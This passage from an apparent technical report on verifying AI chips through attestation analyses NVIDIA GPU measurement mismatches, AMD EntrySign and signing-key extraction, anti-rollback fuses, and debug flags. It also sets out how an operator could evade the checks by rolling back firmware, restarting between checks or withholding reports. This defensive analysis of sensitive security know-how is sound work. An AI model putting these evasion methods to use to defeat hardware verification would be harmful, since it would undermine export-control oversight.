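The table also shows how an untampered card can produce mismatches if software applies the wrong version of the list. In version 1.1.0, entry 14 was reserved, and its expected value in the manifest had every bit set. Since version 1.2.0, the entry has held the debug status, and its expected value has had every bit clear. Entry 18 has had three different meanings in three versions. AMD's server processors present a similar problem. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's counterpart to Intel TDX, newer processors arrange the version numbers in their reports differently, so a verifier has to interpret them according to the processor family.

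### An unexplained mismatch on the H100

*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* is a report that the user lripoll96 posted to nvtrust, NVIDIA's repository for its attestation software. The user was renting an H100 in a confidential virtual machine from Google Cloud. On February 19, 2026, the virtual machine rebooted, and measurement 9 no longer matched its reference value. Stopping the machine completely from Google's console and starting it again fixed the problem. The check also passed after a fresh start on March 1. The next day the machine rebooted automatically, and measurement 9 failed again with the same wrong value as in February. Further reboots did not fix the mismatch.

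The verifier's other checks passed. The signature was valid, the nonce matched, the certificates were good, and the driver and VBIOS versions matched their manifests. The secure-boot and debug fields were empty because of a separate known bug. The user asked what measurement 9 covered and why a reboot would change it when a full stop and start did not. The issue as posted contains no answer, and the ConnectX-8 table doesn't provide one because NVIDIA numbers the two devices' measurements differently. Entry 9 on the network card is a three-byte version number, while measurement 9 on the H100 is a 48-byte value that the verifier's output labels only as "Firmware."

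A verifier who received this report could tell that nobody had altered it after it left the chip, because that would have broken the signature. Random corruption of the firmware was also very unlikely, since randomly damaged data would have produced a different hash each time. The GPU almost certainly measured the same data in March as it had in February.

Tampering remains possible, because an altered firmware image would also give the same wrong hash every time. But altered firmware would have had to get past secure boot, and it is hard to see why it would appear after reboots and disappear after full stops. More plausibly, a reboot restarts the virtual machine without fully resetting the GPU, so something left over from the previous session could affect the measurement. The user suspected something similar after noticing that the failures came when the machine rebooted without releasing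 and reacquiring its hardware.

The successful report after the full stop may have come from a different GPU, because a virtual machine on a public cloud can come back on another one when a customer stops it and starts it again. If so, the report is not evidence about the GPU that failed. Comparing device identifiers from before and after the stop would show whether the GPU changed, but the output that lripoll96 posted doesn't include them.

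Google Cloud's attestation page now lists the mismatch at index 9 as a known issue. Google recommends the same full stop and restart, and says it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. Neither company appears to have published the cause. The notice still helps a verifier, because a fault that affects many customers of one cloud is probably a platform bug.

The false alarm would have locked lripoll96 out of the encrypted disk after every reboot if the disk had relied on a key server like the one described above, which withholds the key after any failed check.

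Until the fix arrives, accepting only the one wrong value that lripoll96 reported for measurement 9 would be much safer than ignoring the measurement, if other affected GPUs turn out to show the same value. Ignoring it would let an attacker change whatever it covers. An attacker can't make altered firmware produce the wrong hash, for the same reason that he can't make it produce the correct one. The wrong value could still reflect a dangerous state, and only NVIDIA can rule that out.

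### A mismatch that NVIDIA did explain

NVIDIA has published an advisory on another harmless mismatch. Some Hopper GPUs develop a fault in one of their memory channels. During the diagnostic tests run before a GPU is returned for replacement, NVIDIA's repair mechanism can permanently switch off the faulty channel by programming fuses on the chip. The GPU still works normally, but the repair changes its measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't accept the new values, so attestation fails. NVIDIA suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams.

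An operator could falsely use this advisory to explain a mismatch, but a verifier can test that explanation. If it is true, upgrading the driver should make the mismatch disappear. Fuse changes are permanent, so the change should also survive a full loss of power, and there should be a record of the diagnostic tests. The advisory can't explain the failures of measurement 9, because lripoll96 was running driver version 580.126.09, much newer than the fix.

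For measurement 9, by contrast, the verifier has no explanation of the mismatch to test. An operator who blames the known bug predicts only that the mismatch will disappear after a full restart, but it would also disappear if the operator secretly restored the genuine firmware.

### Compromised chips whose measurements match

A measurement describes firmware as it was when the chip loaded it at startup. If a flaw in the genuine firmware let an attacker take control of it while it was running, for example by sending it a malformed command, the attacker's code would be in the chip's working memory, but the stored hash would still describe the genuine file. If the verifier then asked for a new report with a new nonce, the root of trust would sign the same hash again, and the report would not show the attacker's code.

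A restart clears the working memory, so an attacker who breaks in there has to do it again each time the chip starts. To make the break-in survive a restart, he has to store something on the server or the card, and measured boot may catch that. If he stays in working memory, the measurements won't change, but a failed attempt may crash the firmware, so the signs to look for would be crashes and restarts.

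An attacker can also run an old release with a known flaw, whose measurements match the manifest for that version.

The most serious case is a compromised root of trust. Measured boot relies on an uncompromised first stage, so an attacker who controls the component that records the hashes or signs the report can forge any measurement. This has happened to AMD server processors.

### EntrySign and the processor's own signature check

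Microcode is a layer of code inside a processor that determines how it carries out instructions. AMD fixes bugs by issuing microcode patches, and the processor should accept a patch only if AMD signed it. In 2024, researchers at Google found a flaw, now known as EntrySign, that let them write patches the processor accepted as AMD's.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post on a public security mailing list, reproduces Google's advisory. To check a signature, the processor first reduces the microcode patch to a short value. A secure hash function would have made it practically impossible to find a second patch with the same value, but AMD used CMAC, which is designed to let two parties who share a secret key detect changes to a message. Anyone who has the key can construct a different message with the same CMAC value. Every processor in the affected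 generations needed the same key, so one leaked key compromised them all. In a later post, Solar Designer quoted Google's finding that AMD had used an example key from a public standards document.

As a demonstration, the researchers wrote a patch that made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. The patch also marked the result as invalid, so that properly written software would not rely on it. Loading a malicious patch requires administrator rights on the server. Cloud customers hope no attacker has these rights, but the owner of an AI data center has them from the start.

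Google's advisory warned that the flaw could undermine SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines, and also "Dynamic Root of Trust Measurement." This technique lets a running computer start a new chain of measurements with a special processor instruction, so that the verifier needn't trust anything that ran earlier. An attacker who controls the microcode may be able to change what that instruction does, so the processor could record the hash of one program and run another.

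AMD's attested report might not have exposed a forged patch either, because it gives the microcode as a version number. That number identifies AMD's code only if nobody else can get the chip to accept code under the same number. A hash of the microcode would have been harder to fake, as long as something other than the microcode computed it.

AMD's fix replaced the weak function with a secure hash. It also updated the AMD Secure Processor, a separate small processor on the same chip, so that the new check was in place before the main cores could load a malicious patch. The Secure Processor also signs the attested reports, so customers can use them to confirm the fix. In its security bulletin, AMD gives the lowest firmware version that a report should show, 24 for the "Milan" generation and 23 for "Genoa." Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds that a complete fix needs new startup firmware from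 the server's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. An owner who wants to keep the flaw can choose not to install the new firmware, but his reports will then show an old version.

After this fix, customers no longer had to rely on the main cores to report their own microcode, but they did have to trust the Secure Processor. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin used only software to take control of the Secure Processor on Milan processors and extract the secret seed from which it derives its signing keys. AMD derives a different key for each firmware version so that an attacker who breaks into old firmware can't sign reports as a newer version. But anyone with the seed can derive all of the keys and sign a valid report for any firmware version, including the one that is supposed to prove that the EntrySign fix is in place.

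Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the server and can rewrite the firmware stored on its motherboard. They extracted a signing key from this generation of processors with an ordinary server, without opening the chip or disturbing its power supply.

Both flaws are in AMD's processors, not NVIDIA's GPUs, but the two kinds of chip often share a server. Gu and colleagues tested their H100s in a machine with AMD EPYC 9004 series processors, which AMD lists as affected by EntrySign. If such a processor runs the program that verifies the GPU's report, malicious microcode could interfere with the verification without tampering with the GPU. Sending the signed report to a verifier on another machine avoids this problem.

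### How an attacker could defeat the signal

An operator can run NVIDIA's verification software on his own server, as lripoll96 did, and forward only the reports that pass. If checks come at predictable times, he can load the genuine firmware beforehand and go back to his own version afterward. Each switch needs a restart, so a verifier that requests reports at random times would force him either to answer with the wrong firmware loaded or not to answer. Google Cloud points out that the host can slow down a customer's access to AMD's Secure Processor, so a late report isn't necessarily suspicious.

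An operator can explain away a mismatch too easily. He can't deny that the chip produced the wrong hash, because it is in a signed message, but as long as the manufacturer doesn't say what each measurement covers, he can blame a bug and the verifier can't contradict him. NVIDIA could weaken this excuse with little effort by publishing a table for its GPUs like the one for the ConnectX-8. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* similarly lists what goes into each numbered register for virtual machines. A verifier would treat a mismatch in measurement 9 very differently if they knew it covered, say, a settings file rather than the code that enforces access controls.

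On a chip with a sound root of trust, changing the value before the chip signs it is by far the hardest of the four, so a mismatch deserves more weight than an odd temperature reading. If an attacker succeeds, though, that chip's measurements can't be relied on as evidence. For Milan processors, Shen and Qin's work is enough reason to stop treating a matching report as proof that the firmware is genuine when the owner is under suspicion.

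On most chips, the attacker's best option is to leave no trace. If he only needs to falsify the readings, he can alter the driver, which the GPU doesn't measure. To control the GPU's firmware, he needs a flaw that he can exploit after startup. Flaws in the current release are hard to find and stop working once NVIDIA fixes them. Flaws in older releases are easier to find, because attackers can use security updates to work out where to look. The verifier also chooses its manifest according to the version in the report, so an old release will match and pass unless the verifier separately checks whether that version is still acceptable.

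## Old firmware, version numbers and anti-rollback fuses

An attacker who can't get modified firmware past secure boot may be able to install an old release instead (a rollback). The old release is genuine, so it passes the signature and measurement checks, but its flaws are better known. In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw without technical details, and about four years later Shen and Qin worked out how to exploit it. AMD had long since fixed the flaw, but Shen and Qin could reinstall the old firmware.

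### Ordinary and security version numbers

The ordinary version number usually goes up with every release, while the security version number goes up only with a security fix. If one release improves fan control and the next closes a security hole, the ordinary number rises twice and the security version number once. A verifier can then refuse vulnerable firmware by setting a minimum security version number. With only ordinary version numbers, it would need a list of unsafe releases.

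NVIDIA reports both kinds of version number for its ConnectX-8 network card, but the first version of its measurement list swapped the labels of two entries, calling entry 7 a security version number and entry 10 an ordinary one. This was probably a documentation error, since the entries' sizes have not changed, but a verifier that followed the list would have checked the wrong number against its minimum. For the older ConnectX-7, NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* lists hashes for four stages of boot firmware but no security version number. A verifier has to work out from the hashes which release the card is running, then look up whether that release is still safe.

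AMD gives each piece of firmware its own security version number. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), Milan and Genoa processors have four: one for the main cores' microcode and three for firmware on the Secure Processor, which signs the reports. The newer Turin generation has five. An attacker needs only one outdated component, so a verifier has to set a minimum version number for each.

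A firmware fix doesn't always raise the security version number. AMD's bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD released the fix for Milan servers in December 2025, eight months before the bulletin, and left the boot loader's security version number unchanged. A verifier that checked only that number could not have told whether the fix was installed. The bulletin lists a "Platform Info Bit" for each fix, apparently a flag in the attested report that shows whether the fix is present. AMD treated the fix as an extra precaution because the attack requires physical access, which its threat model excludes. But an operator who owns the servers has physical access, so an auditor should check the flag.

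### How fuses set a floor

Anti-rollback fuses stop a chip from running old firmware, which a verifier's minimum version doesn't do. The fuses record the lowest security version that the chip will accept, and code in the boot ROM checks each new image's version against it before letting the image run.

Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust, has the most detailed public description of anti-rollback fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and the design is meant for data-center devices including GPUs. The AI chips these companies sell today may not contain it.

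CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* explains why the fuses run out. Each fuse is a bit that the chip can change from 0 to 1 by burning it, but never change back. In ordinary binary, going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) requires changing two bits back to 0, so the chip instead burns one more fuse for each step, and the number of burned fuses is the floor. A comparable counter from Microchip uses 255 fuses to hold a number that would fit in eight ordinary bits. The Caliptra specification also recommends three copies of each fuse for some components, in case one fails. Caliptra's main firmware has 128 bits for its floor, but the specification's sample configuration gives other components only eight bits each. Several components may also have to share a floor.

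A chip with 32 anti-rollback fuse steps can never raise its minimum firmware version number above 32. Once it reaches that limit, it keeps enforcing the minimum, but its hardware will not block releases found to be vulnerable afterward.

The other reason to go slowly is that nobody can lower the floor once it has been raised. Suppose release 8 crashes under heavy load. An operator can return to release 7 only if the floor is still 7 or lower. If the manufacturer has raised it to 8, the operator has to wait for a new release numbered 8 or higher. The Caliptra specification therefore lets a release have a security version number of 10 but a floor of only 7, so that the deployer can still go back to 7, 8 or 9. Caliptra's own core firmware doesn't allow this, because its floor rises automatically when the chip authenticates a higher-numbered image.

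Only ROM code can burn the version fuses, and only when a signed image requires it, so an attacker who takes over the running firmware can't raise the minimum version and lock the owner out. Burning a separate fuse disables anti-rollback protection, after which the chip accepts any signed release and never raises the minimum version again. The specification forbids burning this fuse on production devices and recommends that the ROM enforce the rule by checking the chip's lifecycle state. An auditor would want the attested report to include the fuse's state, because a chip with the fuse burned doesn't enforce the minimum version it reports.

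### A chip that reports 7, then 5, then 7

Suppose a chip's fuses allow security version 4 and above, the current release is 7, and the verifier requires at least 6. The chip reports 7 on Monday, 5 on Tuesday and 7 again on Wednesday.

| Report | Chip (floor of 4) | Verifier (minimum of 6) | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: 7 | Runs the firmware | Accepts the report | Has the current release installed |
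| Tuesday: 5 | Runs the firmware, because 5 is above the floor | Rejects the report, although the signature, nonce and measurements are all good | Knows whether the rollback was deliberate |
| Wednesday: 7 | Runs the firmware | Accepts the report if it ignores the history | Has to explain Tuesday if anyone asks |

The manufacturer sees none of this unless the reports go to a service that it runs. If the verifier keeps no history, the only record is one failed check, which may look like any other. A verifier that compares reports will detect that the chip went back to an older firmware version, which ordinary updating doesn't explain.

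There are harmless explanations. The operator may have gone back to version 5 because version 7 caused problems, then found a workaround. The chip may also have recovered automatically from a failed boot. Shen and Qin describe how AMD's boot ROM loads a backup copy of the boot loader when the main copy fails its checks, and that backup may be old if the operator updates only the main copy. The verifier can test both explanations. An operator who had trouble with version 7 probably saw it on many chips and has records of the crashes. A chip that fell back to its backup copy should do so again if somebody repeats the failure.

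A more careful attacker would stay on 6 rather than report 5. The verifier accepts 6, although by the definition of a security version number it lacks at least one security fix. The verifier presumably does this to give honest operators time to update, but the attacker gets the same time. Raising the minimum to 7 would close this gap. The verifier could do so on the day of the release, because the minimum is set in its own software and can easily be lowered again if the release turns out to be bad. However, it would then get false alarms from everyone who updates late.

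### What AMD's first design got wrong

The value of Wednesday's report depends on whether the attacker could have learned something on Tuesday that lets him falsely claim version 7. An attacker could do this on Naples, AMD's first generation of EPYC server processors.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (*Insecure Until Proven Updated*, 2019) analyzed the attestation system of SEV, AMD's technology for encrypting a virtual machine's memory. AMD had fixed the flaws that let them run their own code on the security processor, but its Naples processors had no protection against rollback, so the researchers could return an updated server to vulnerable firmware. They then extracted the private attestation keys of three processors. As proof, they published a signature of the paper's title that anybody could check against AMD's certificates.

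The key did not change with the firmware and remained valid for the life of the processor. An attacker could roll the firmware back once, copy the key, reinstall the latest release and keep using the stolen key. The chip reported a firmware version, but nothing except the firmware confirmed it, so an attacker who controlled the firmware could report any version.

An attacker with a key from any one SEV processor could pretend to be a genuine AMD server, or pose as the destination for a virtual machine moving off a fully updated one. AMD told the researchers that it could make processors reject all existing firmware by revoking the key that authenticated it. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Revoking that key still wouldn't have stopped an attacker from using attestation keys they had already copied.

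Buhren and colleagues proposed making the attestation key depend on the firmware version. The boot ROM would combine the chip's secret with the version of the next piece of firmware, pass on only the result, and block further access to the secret. A key stolen from old firmware would then fail to match AMD's certificate for the new version.

### Keys that depend on the version

AMD adopted the same basic idea in SEV-SNP, SEV's successor, which arrived with the Milan generation in 2021. The signing key is now a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), and a chip has a different one for each combination of firmware versions. Shen and Qin worked out how the chip derives it. The boot ROM starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware:

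seed for version *v* = root seed hashed (255 − *v*) times

The chip hashes the root seed 248 times for firmware with security version 7 and 250 times for version 5. Anyone with the seed for version 7 can hash it twice more to get the seed for version 5. Getting the version 7 seed from the version 5 seed would require reversing the hash, which is practically impossible. The chip repeats the procedure for the other pieces of firmware and derives the signing key from the final result.

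AMD can calculate the same keys, and its server issues a certificate that names the chip and its firmware versions. If the chip in the example worked this way, an attacker who took it over on Tuesday could steal the key for version 5 but couldn't sign Wednesday's report as version 7. An attacker who controls the firmware that writes a plain field can put a false version there, but making the same claim with a VCEK also requires a key that the old firmware never had.

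The old key continues to work for reports that list version 5. AMD's certificates are valid for seven years, so the verifier still has to enforce a minimum version.

AMD's reports contain several version fields, and only one determines the key. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, describes four:

- The *current* version is what the chip is running.
- The *committed* version is the lowest it will go back to.
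- The *launch* version is what it was running when the customer's virtual machine started.
- The *reported* version determines the key, and the operator may set it below the committed version to avoid disruption during an update.

A chip on version 7 may therefore report version 5 without any tampering. Powell's slides suggest checking the committed version to see whether the firmware includes the necessary fixes. That works if the firmware hasn't been compromised, but an attacker who had taken over version 5 could write 7 in the current and committed fields, leave 5 in the reported field and sign with the key for version 5. All signature and certificate checks would pass. A verifier that suspects the operator should therefore apply its minimum to the reported version as well, and ask operators to raise the reported version promptly after each update.

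The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, ties the key to the firmware's contents. Each stage of the boot process combines the secret it received with a hash of the next stage's code and passes on only the result. Changing one byte of that code changes every later secret and the keys derived from them, so an old release can't sign with a new release's key even if both have the same version number. The drawback, as Shen and Qin point out, is that newer firmware can no longer produce the keys for older versions, and the manufacturer can't issue several releases under one security version number without changing the key. Caliptra uses DICE, and Gu and colleagues' reconstruction suggests that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do something similar.

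Both schemes fail if an attacker gets the secret they start from, as Shen and Qin did on Milan. With the root seed, they could sign reports even for versions that AMD had never released. Earlier researchers had needed physical attacks to get the seed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step of the attack a legacy problem that firmware has prevented since 2021. The fix protects a server that stays on modern firmware, but a suspected operator can install the old release. When Shen and Qin reported the extraction itself, AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack depended on that first step.

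### What a verifier can find out about the floor

The server's operator controls AMD's committed version, which sets the oldest firmware the chip can return to. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a command that the server's administrator uses to commit the installed firmware and prevent a return to earlier releases. An operator who wants to keep a vulnerable release available can delay giving the command. According to Shen and Qin, the committed version doesn't cover the boot loader on Milan. They also note that AMD has published nothing about how it protects the root seed.

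The claims in NVIDIA's GPU verifier output include the driver and VBIOS versions, but not a security version number or a minimum allowed version. The GPUs may well have anti-rollback fuses, but a verifier can't determine their setting from these claims. It would have to reject specific old driver and VBIOS releases based on NVIDIA's security bulletins.

### Hiding or excusing a rollback

An attacker can most easily avoid the signal by using a release that the verifier still accepts. He can also roll back between checks if they come at predictable times. AMD's launch version makes this slightly harder, because a virtual machine that started on version 5 will still show version 5 after the operator updates the firmware. The attacker can get around this by shutting the machine down before the next check. An operator can also withhold a report that would show the old version, and a verifier with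 no rule about missing reports will find the gap less suspicious than the old version number.

Falsifying the firmware version number is much harder than it was in 2019, except on processors whose root secret has leaked. On those, a verifier who suspects the operator can't rely on the version number. A forger might claim a version that doesn't exist yet, but the certificate wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because AMD's specification lets customers fetch certificates for future versions. The verifier should therefore set a maximum version as well as a minimum, though this won't catch a competent forger, who will claim the current release.

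Excuses for old firmware are the hardest to rule out, because honest operators sometimes return to earlier releases. The verifier can require operators to announce each rollback in advance, listing the affected chips and the reason. Operators can't announce automatic recovery in advance, so a chip that reverts to old firmware by itself should do no work until it has updated and produced a new report. An operator who breaks either rule may still be innocent, but can no longer explain the old version as routine maintenance.

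## Debug and lifecycle flags

Measurements and version numbers describe the firmware a chip loaded, but someone with debug access can interfere with the chip while that firmware runs. Engineers use this access to find faults. Depending on the chip, they can pause a processor mid-program, read its memory, change values and let it continue. The usual hardware connection is JTAG (Joint Test Action Group). An attacker with the same access might copy secret keys or alter a measurement before the chip signs it.

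Factories need debug access to test chips, but customers shouldn't receive chips that still allow it. Rambus, which sells security designs to chipmakers, warns that a test port left open in the field could become a back door for reading keys. Manufacturers therefore lock the ports before shipping and have to unlock them when a customer returns a faulty chip. The lifecycle state records which stage a chip is in and often determines which ports are open.

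### From factory to disposal

Arm, which designs processors for other companies to build, has its own format for attested reports, which requires the device's lifecycle state. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, describes the states. A device starts in assembly and test, then goes through provisioning, when the manufacturer sets up the root of trust. It spends its working life in the "secured" state and is finally decommissioned. A secured device can also enter a debug state, and Arm distinguishes debugging the root of trust from debugging everything else.

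A verifier can trust reports from a device that is secured, or that allows debugging only outside the root of trust (RoT). Once somebody can debug the RoT, nothing in the report is reliable, including the lifecycle state, because that person could make the device report that it is secured. One table in Arm's document labels the trustworthy debug state "Non-Recoverable PSA RoT Debug", which is nearly the opposite of what the text describes. A programmer working only from that table might write a verifier that rejects reports it should accept.

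The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, from the industry standards group DMTF, defines the messages that NVIDIA's GPUs use to send their measurements. It lists six device modes: manufacturing, validation, normal operation, recovery, return for repair, and decommissioned. Debugging has its own set of bits, so a device can report that it is in normal operation with debugging active.

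NVIDIA's list of GPU claims has no lifecycle state. It has a debug claim, which is "enabled" or "disabled," and a secure-boot claim, which is true or false. "Enabled" could mean that somebody has full control of the root of trust or that a minor diagnostic is on. Arm's lifecycle states would distinguish these cases. The secure-boot claim reflects a setting, so it would presumably stay true if an attacker bypassed the signature check without turning it off. The GPU does measure its fuses, so a chip in a factory or repair state might fail the measurement check, but the failure wouldn't identify the lifecycle state as the cause.

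### The five debug values

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, the RFC 9711 standard by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, has a finer scale for debug status. The scale covers hardware ports and privileged software that can inspect or change memory across the system.

| Value | What it means now | What it rules out about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Enabled | At least one debug facility is on, even if only the manufacturer can use it | Nothing |
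| Disabled | All debug facilities are off, but somebody may be able to turn them on | Nothing |
| Disabled since boot | All are off | Any debugging since the device last started |
| Disabled permanently | All are off, and only the manufacturer can turn them on | Any debugging since the last start, and debugging by anyone except the manufacturer since the lock took effect |
| Disabled fully and permanently | All are off, and nobody can turn them on | Any debugging since the last start or since the lock took effect, whichever came first |

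Each level of disabling includes the assurances of the levels below it. The standard has no field for the date of a permanent lock, so even the strongest value doesn't rule out debugging before the lock. A verifier that keeps old reports can narrow the period when debugging could have happened, since a chip that reported "disabled fully and permanently" in March should have been closed to debugging ever since.

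Each part of a device has to report its own debug status, because the standard forbids a verifier from assuming that a value for one part covers another. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a combined format for servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The format has one debug field for the protected virtual machine and others for its boot process, its operating system's kernel and the hypervisor.

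NVIDIA's debug claim has the same name as the standard's field but uses only two of the field's five values. A verifier should give NVIDIA's "disabled" its weakest meaning, that debugging was off when the chip made the report. The Open Compute Project's profile allows all five values, but its example message mislabels the value 2 as "disabled." In the standard, 1 means disabled and 2 means disabled since boot, so a manufacturer that copied the example would claim debugging had been off since boot when it meant only that debugging was off.

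### Opened on Monday, closed before Tuesday

Suppose somebody opens a production chip for debugging on Monday and returns it to production mode that evening. When the verifier requests a report on Tuesday, the root of trust returns an accurate one.

If the chip hasn't restarted since the debugging, the best value it can report is "disabled," because the three stronger values require that debugging has been off since the last start. A verifier that normally sees "disabled since boot" from this chip would detect the drop. With NVIDIA's two values, the chip would report "disabled" both before and after the debugging.

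A restart on Monday night removes the evidence. The chip can then accurately report "disabled since boot." It can also report "disabled permanently" if the manufacturer did the debugging, because that value leaves the manufacturer's own access in place. "Disabled fully and permanently" would be accurate only if somebody applied the lock after the session. The restart might show up in a boot count, if the chip reports one.

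NVIDIA publishes more about debugging on its network cards than on its GPUs. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* lists two bits for each of three kinds of debug token, which are apparently permissions to unlock debugging. One bit shows whether the token is in use, and the other shows whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. The reference value has all these bits clear, so applying a token would cause a mismatch until the card next resets.

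DMTF's specification has a bit that shows whether invasive debugging has been active at least once since the device left manufacturing, so it would reveal Monday's session even after a restart. Invasive debugging generally means stopping or changing the chip, while non-invasive debugging only observes it. The specification has no such lasting bit for non-invasive debugging, although observing a chip may be enough to learn a secret. Reporting any of this is optional. The specification reserves measurement 254 for it, but NVIDIA's list of measurements for the ConnectX-9 ends at 51.

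DMTF lets the manufacturer decide how to store the bit. Ordinary rewritable memory would be a poor choice, because the person doing the debugging might be able to clear the bit. The chip could instead burn a fuse, which it should do before opening the debug port so that an interruption can't leave a session unrecorded. But one fuse can record only that debugging has happened at least once, so if a legitimate repair has already burned it, it can't record later sessions.

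A change in the GPU's attestation key could also preserve evidence of debugging. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the GPU regenerates this key deterministically at every full reset. But if Gu and colleagues are right about how the GPU derives the key, debugging that doesn't alter the fused secret or the measured firmware wouldn't change it.

Tschofenig and colleagues note that Arm's lifecycle state can affect the identity a device derives. If a chip used a different key while in debug mode, an engineer debugging it on Monday couldn't sign as a production chip, much as AMD's version-dependent keys stop old firmware from signing as new. But the usual key would return once debug mode ended on Tuesday. The change would last only if the chip derived its key partly from the debug fuse. An attacker who later controlled the firmware then couldn't recover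 the old key, provided the hardware had kept the fused secret from the debugger. To detect the change, the verifier would need the old public key for comparison and would have to rule out a firmware update, which also changes the key.

The most informative record would be a count of debug sessions. The chip could burn a fuse for each session and refuse further debugging when none were left. A verifier could compare the count with the manufacturer's records. A count of two on a chip with only one recorded repair would need explaining. The Open Compute Project's profile allows such a count in its private fields, but NVIDIA's published GPU claims don't include one.

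### NVIDIA's developer mode

Confidential computing on Hopper GPUs can be off, on, or in a developer mode called CC-DevTools. Programmers use GPU performance counters to find slow parts of their code. When confidential computing is on, the GPU blocks these counters because somebody could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. CC-DevTools unblocks them and leaves the encryption running.

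The attested report shows whether this mode is on. If it is, a customer with confidential data should refuse to use the GPU. For an export-control auditor, the mode is weak evidence of tampering, because performance counters give much less control than JTAG and the most likely cause is a developer who forgot to switch back.

Using CC-DevTools mode leaves little trace once the GPU has switched to another mode. Whoever controls the hypervisor can change the mode, and the change takes effect when the GPU resets. During the reset, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and registers to protect the previous user's data, which also destroys most evidence of what that user was doing.

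Nertney also states that JTAG is disabled while the GPU is in confidential mode. This is reassuring for cloud customers but less so for auditors, because Fleet Intelligence checks integrity only outside that mode. NVIDIA may well lock JTAG on every production GPU, but Nertney's statement covers only GPUs in confidential mode.

### When the fields are empty

The H100 output that lripoll96 posted in 2026 had no value for either the debug claim or the secure-boot claim. The user called this a known issue and cited the number of an internal NVIDIA bug report.

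Two other readings in the post do not fill the gap. NVIDIA's command-line tool showed that the GPU was in production mode rather than CC-DevTools, but this reading came from software in the virtual machine, and the chip did not sign it. The virtual machine's secure boot was on, but that protects its operating system, not the GPU's firmware.

Under the Entity Attestation Token standard, a missing debug status means only that the device hasn't reported one. The Open Compute Project's profile requires the field, so a report without it would violate the profile. Neither rule settles how suspicious a verifier should be of a missing status. Treating it as "disabled" gives attackers a reason to remove the field, but treating it as "enabled" means rejecting every GPU that omits it because of a bug.

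The verifier should first find out where the value went missing. The output lripoll96 posted came from verification software, so the GPU may have signed a debug status that the software failed to read. An operator could also have edited this output, which the chip's signature doesn't cover, so the verifier should ask for the signed report and check it with its own software.

Better formats would make the cause easier to find. Kostal and colleagues put the device's own claims in one part of the result and the verifier's conclusions in another. DMTF pairs each debug bit with a second bit that shows whether the device can report that state. Without the second bit, a zero could mean that no debugging has taken place or that the device doesn't track it.

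If every H100 with the same software returns an empty field, the empty field is not evidence for or against tampering (the likelihood ratio is 1). It is more suspicious if the same GPU reported "disabled" last week and its software hasn't changed since. Until someone explains the change, the verifier should record the status as unknown and withhold anything that depends on debugging being off, such as the key to an encrypted disk.

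### Repairs as an explanation

An operator can blame signs of debugging on a repair, and will often be right. Suppose that in a fleet of 100,000 chips, ten have been tampered with through the debug port and another 1,000 have come back from genuine repairs. If all of these chips have DMTF's lasting debug bit set, only about 1% of the chips with the bit set have been tampered with. These numbers are invented, but repaired chips could easily outnumber tampered ones by this much.

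If the manufacturer's records accounted for 990 of the 1,000 repairs, the verifier would have 20 chips left to investigate, half of them tampered with. The records would need to include each chip's identity, the dates it arrived and left, and whether anyone opened it for debugging. If a chip seems to be sending reports from the operator's data center while the records show it at the manufacturer for repair, either the repair record is wrong or somebody has copied the chip's key.

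Some debugging happens at the customer's site, so there may be no shipping record. NVIDIA's network cards report debug-token details that include the card's unique identifier. This suggests that NVIDIA authorizes debugging one card at a time, in which case it could keep a list of every token it issues. A debug session with no matching token on that list would point to a stolen authorization key or a way to bypass the debug lock. A matching token would show that NVIDIA approved the session, but not what the engineer did during it.

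An attacker could send a chip for a genuine repair to get the lasting bit set, then open the chip again later. A single bit can't reveal the second opening, but a count of sessions could. The attacker could also bribe someone at a repair center to open the chip and log the work as routine, in which case the count would match the records.

### Keeping the flags clean

Many attackers won't need the debug port. Shen and Qin took over AMD's security processor using only software, and such an attack need not change any debug flag. An attacker who does need the port can restart the chip before Fleet Intelligence's next daily check.

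Falsifying the debug status before the chip signs it is usually hard, but an attacker who can invasively debug the root of trust has enough control to do it. The flag is therefore least reliable when the debugging is most serious. A production chip that reports debugging as enabled still warrants prompt investigation, because sound chips in production should rarely do so. A report that debugging is disabled is much less informative, since a careful attacker's chip will report the same.

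The repair excuse is easier to test than blaming an unexplained bug, because the operator has to name a repair that the manufacturer can confirm or deny from its own records. For now, though, a verifier relying on NVIDIA's GPU claims may never know to ask about a repair, because after a restart those claims don't show that anyone opened the chip.

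## Counters, restored state and missing reports

A chip that gives clean reports on Monday and Tuesday could still have run other firmware on Monday night, or signed reports that the operator threw away. Lundblade and colleagues require every nonce to contain at least 64 bits of randomness, so an attacker can't guess one and prepare a report for it. A matching nonce therefore proves that the report is new, but it isn't evidence of what the chip did in the hours before.

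A chip could keep a monotonic counter, which can only go up, and add one to it each time it signs a report, including the number as a signed field. The verifier could then tell whether the chip signed any other reports between two that arrived.

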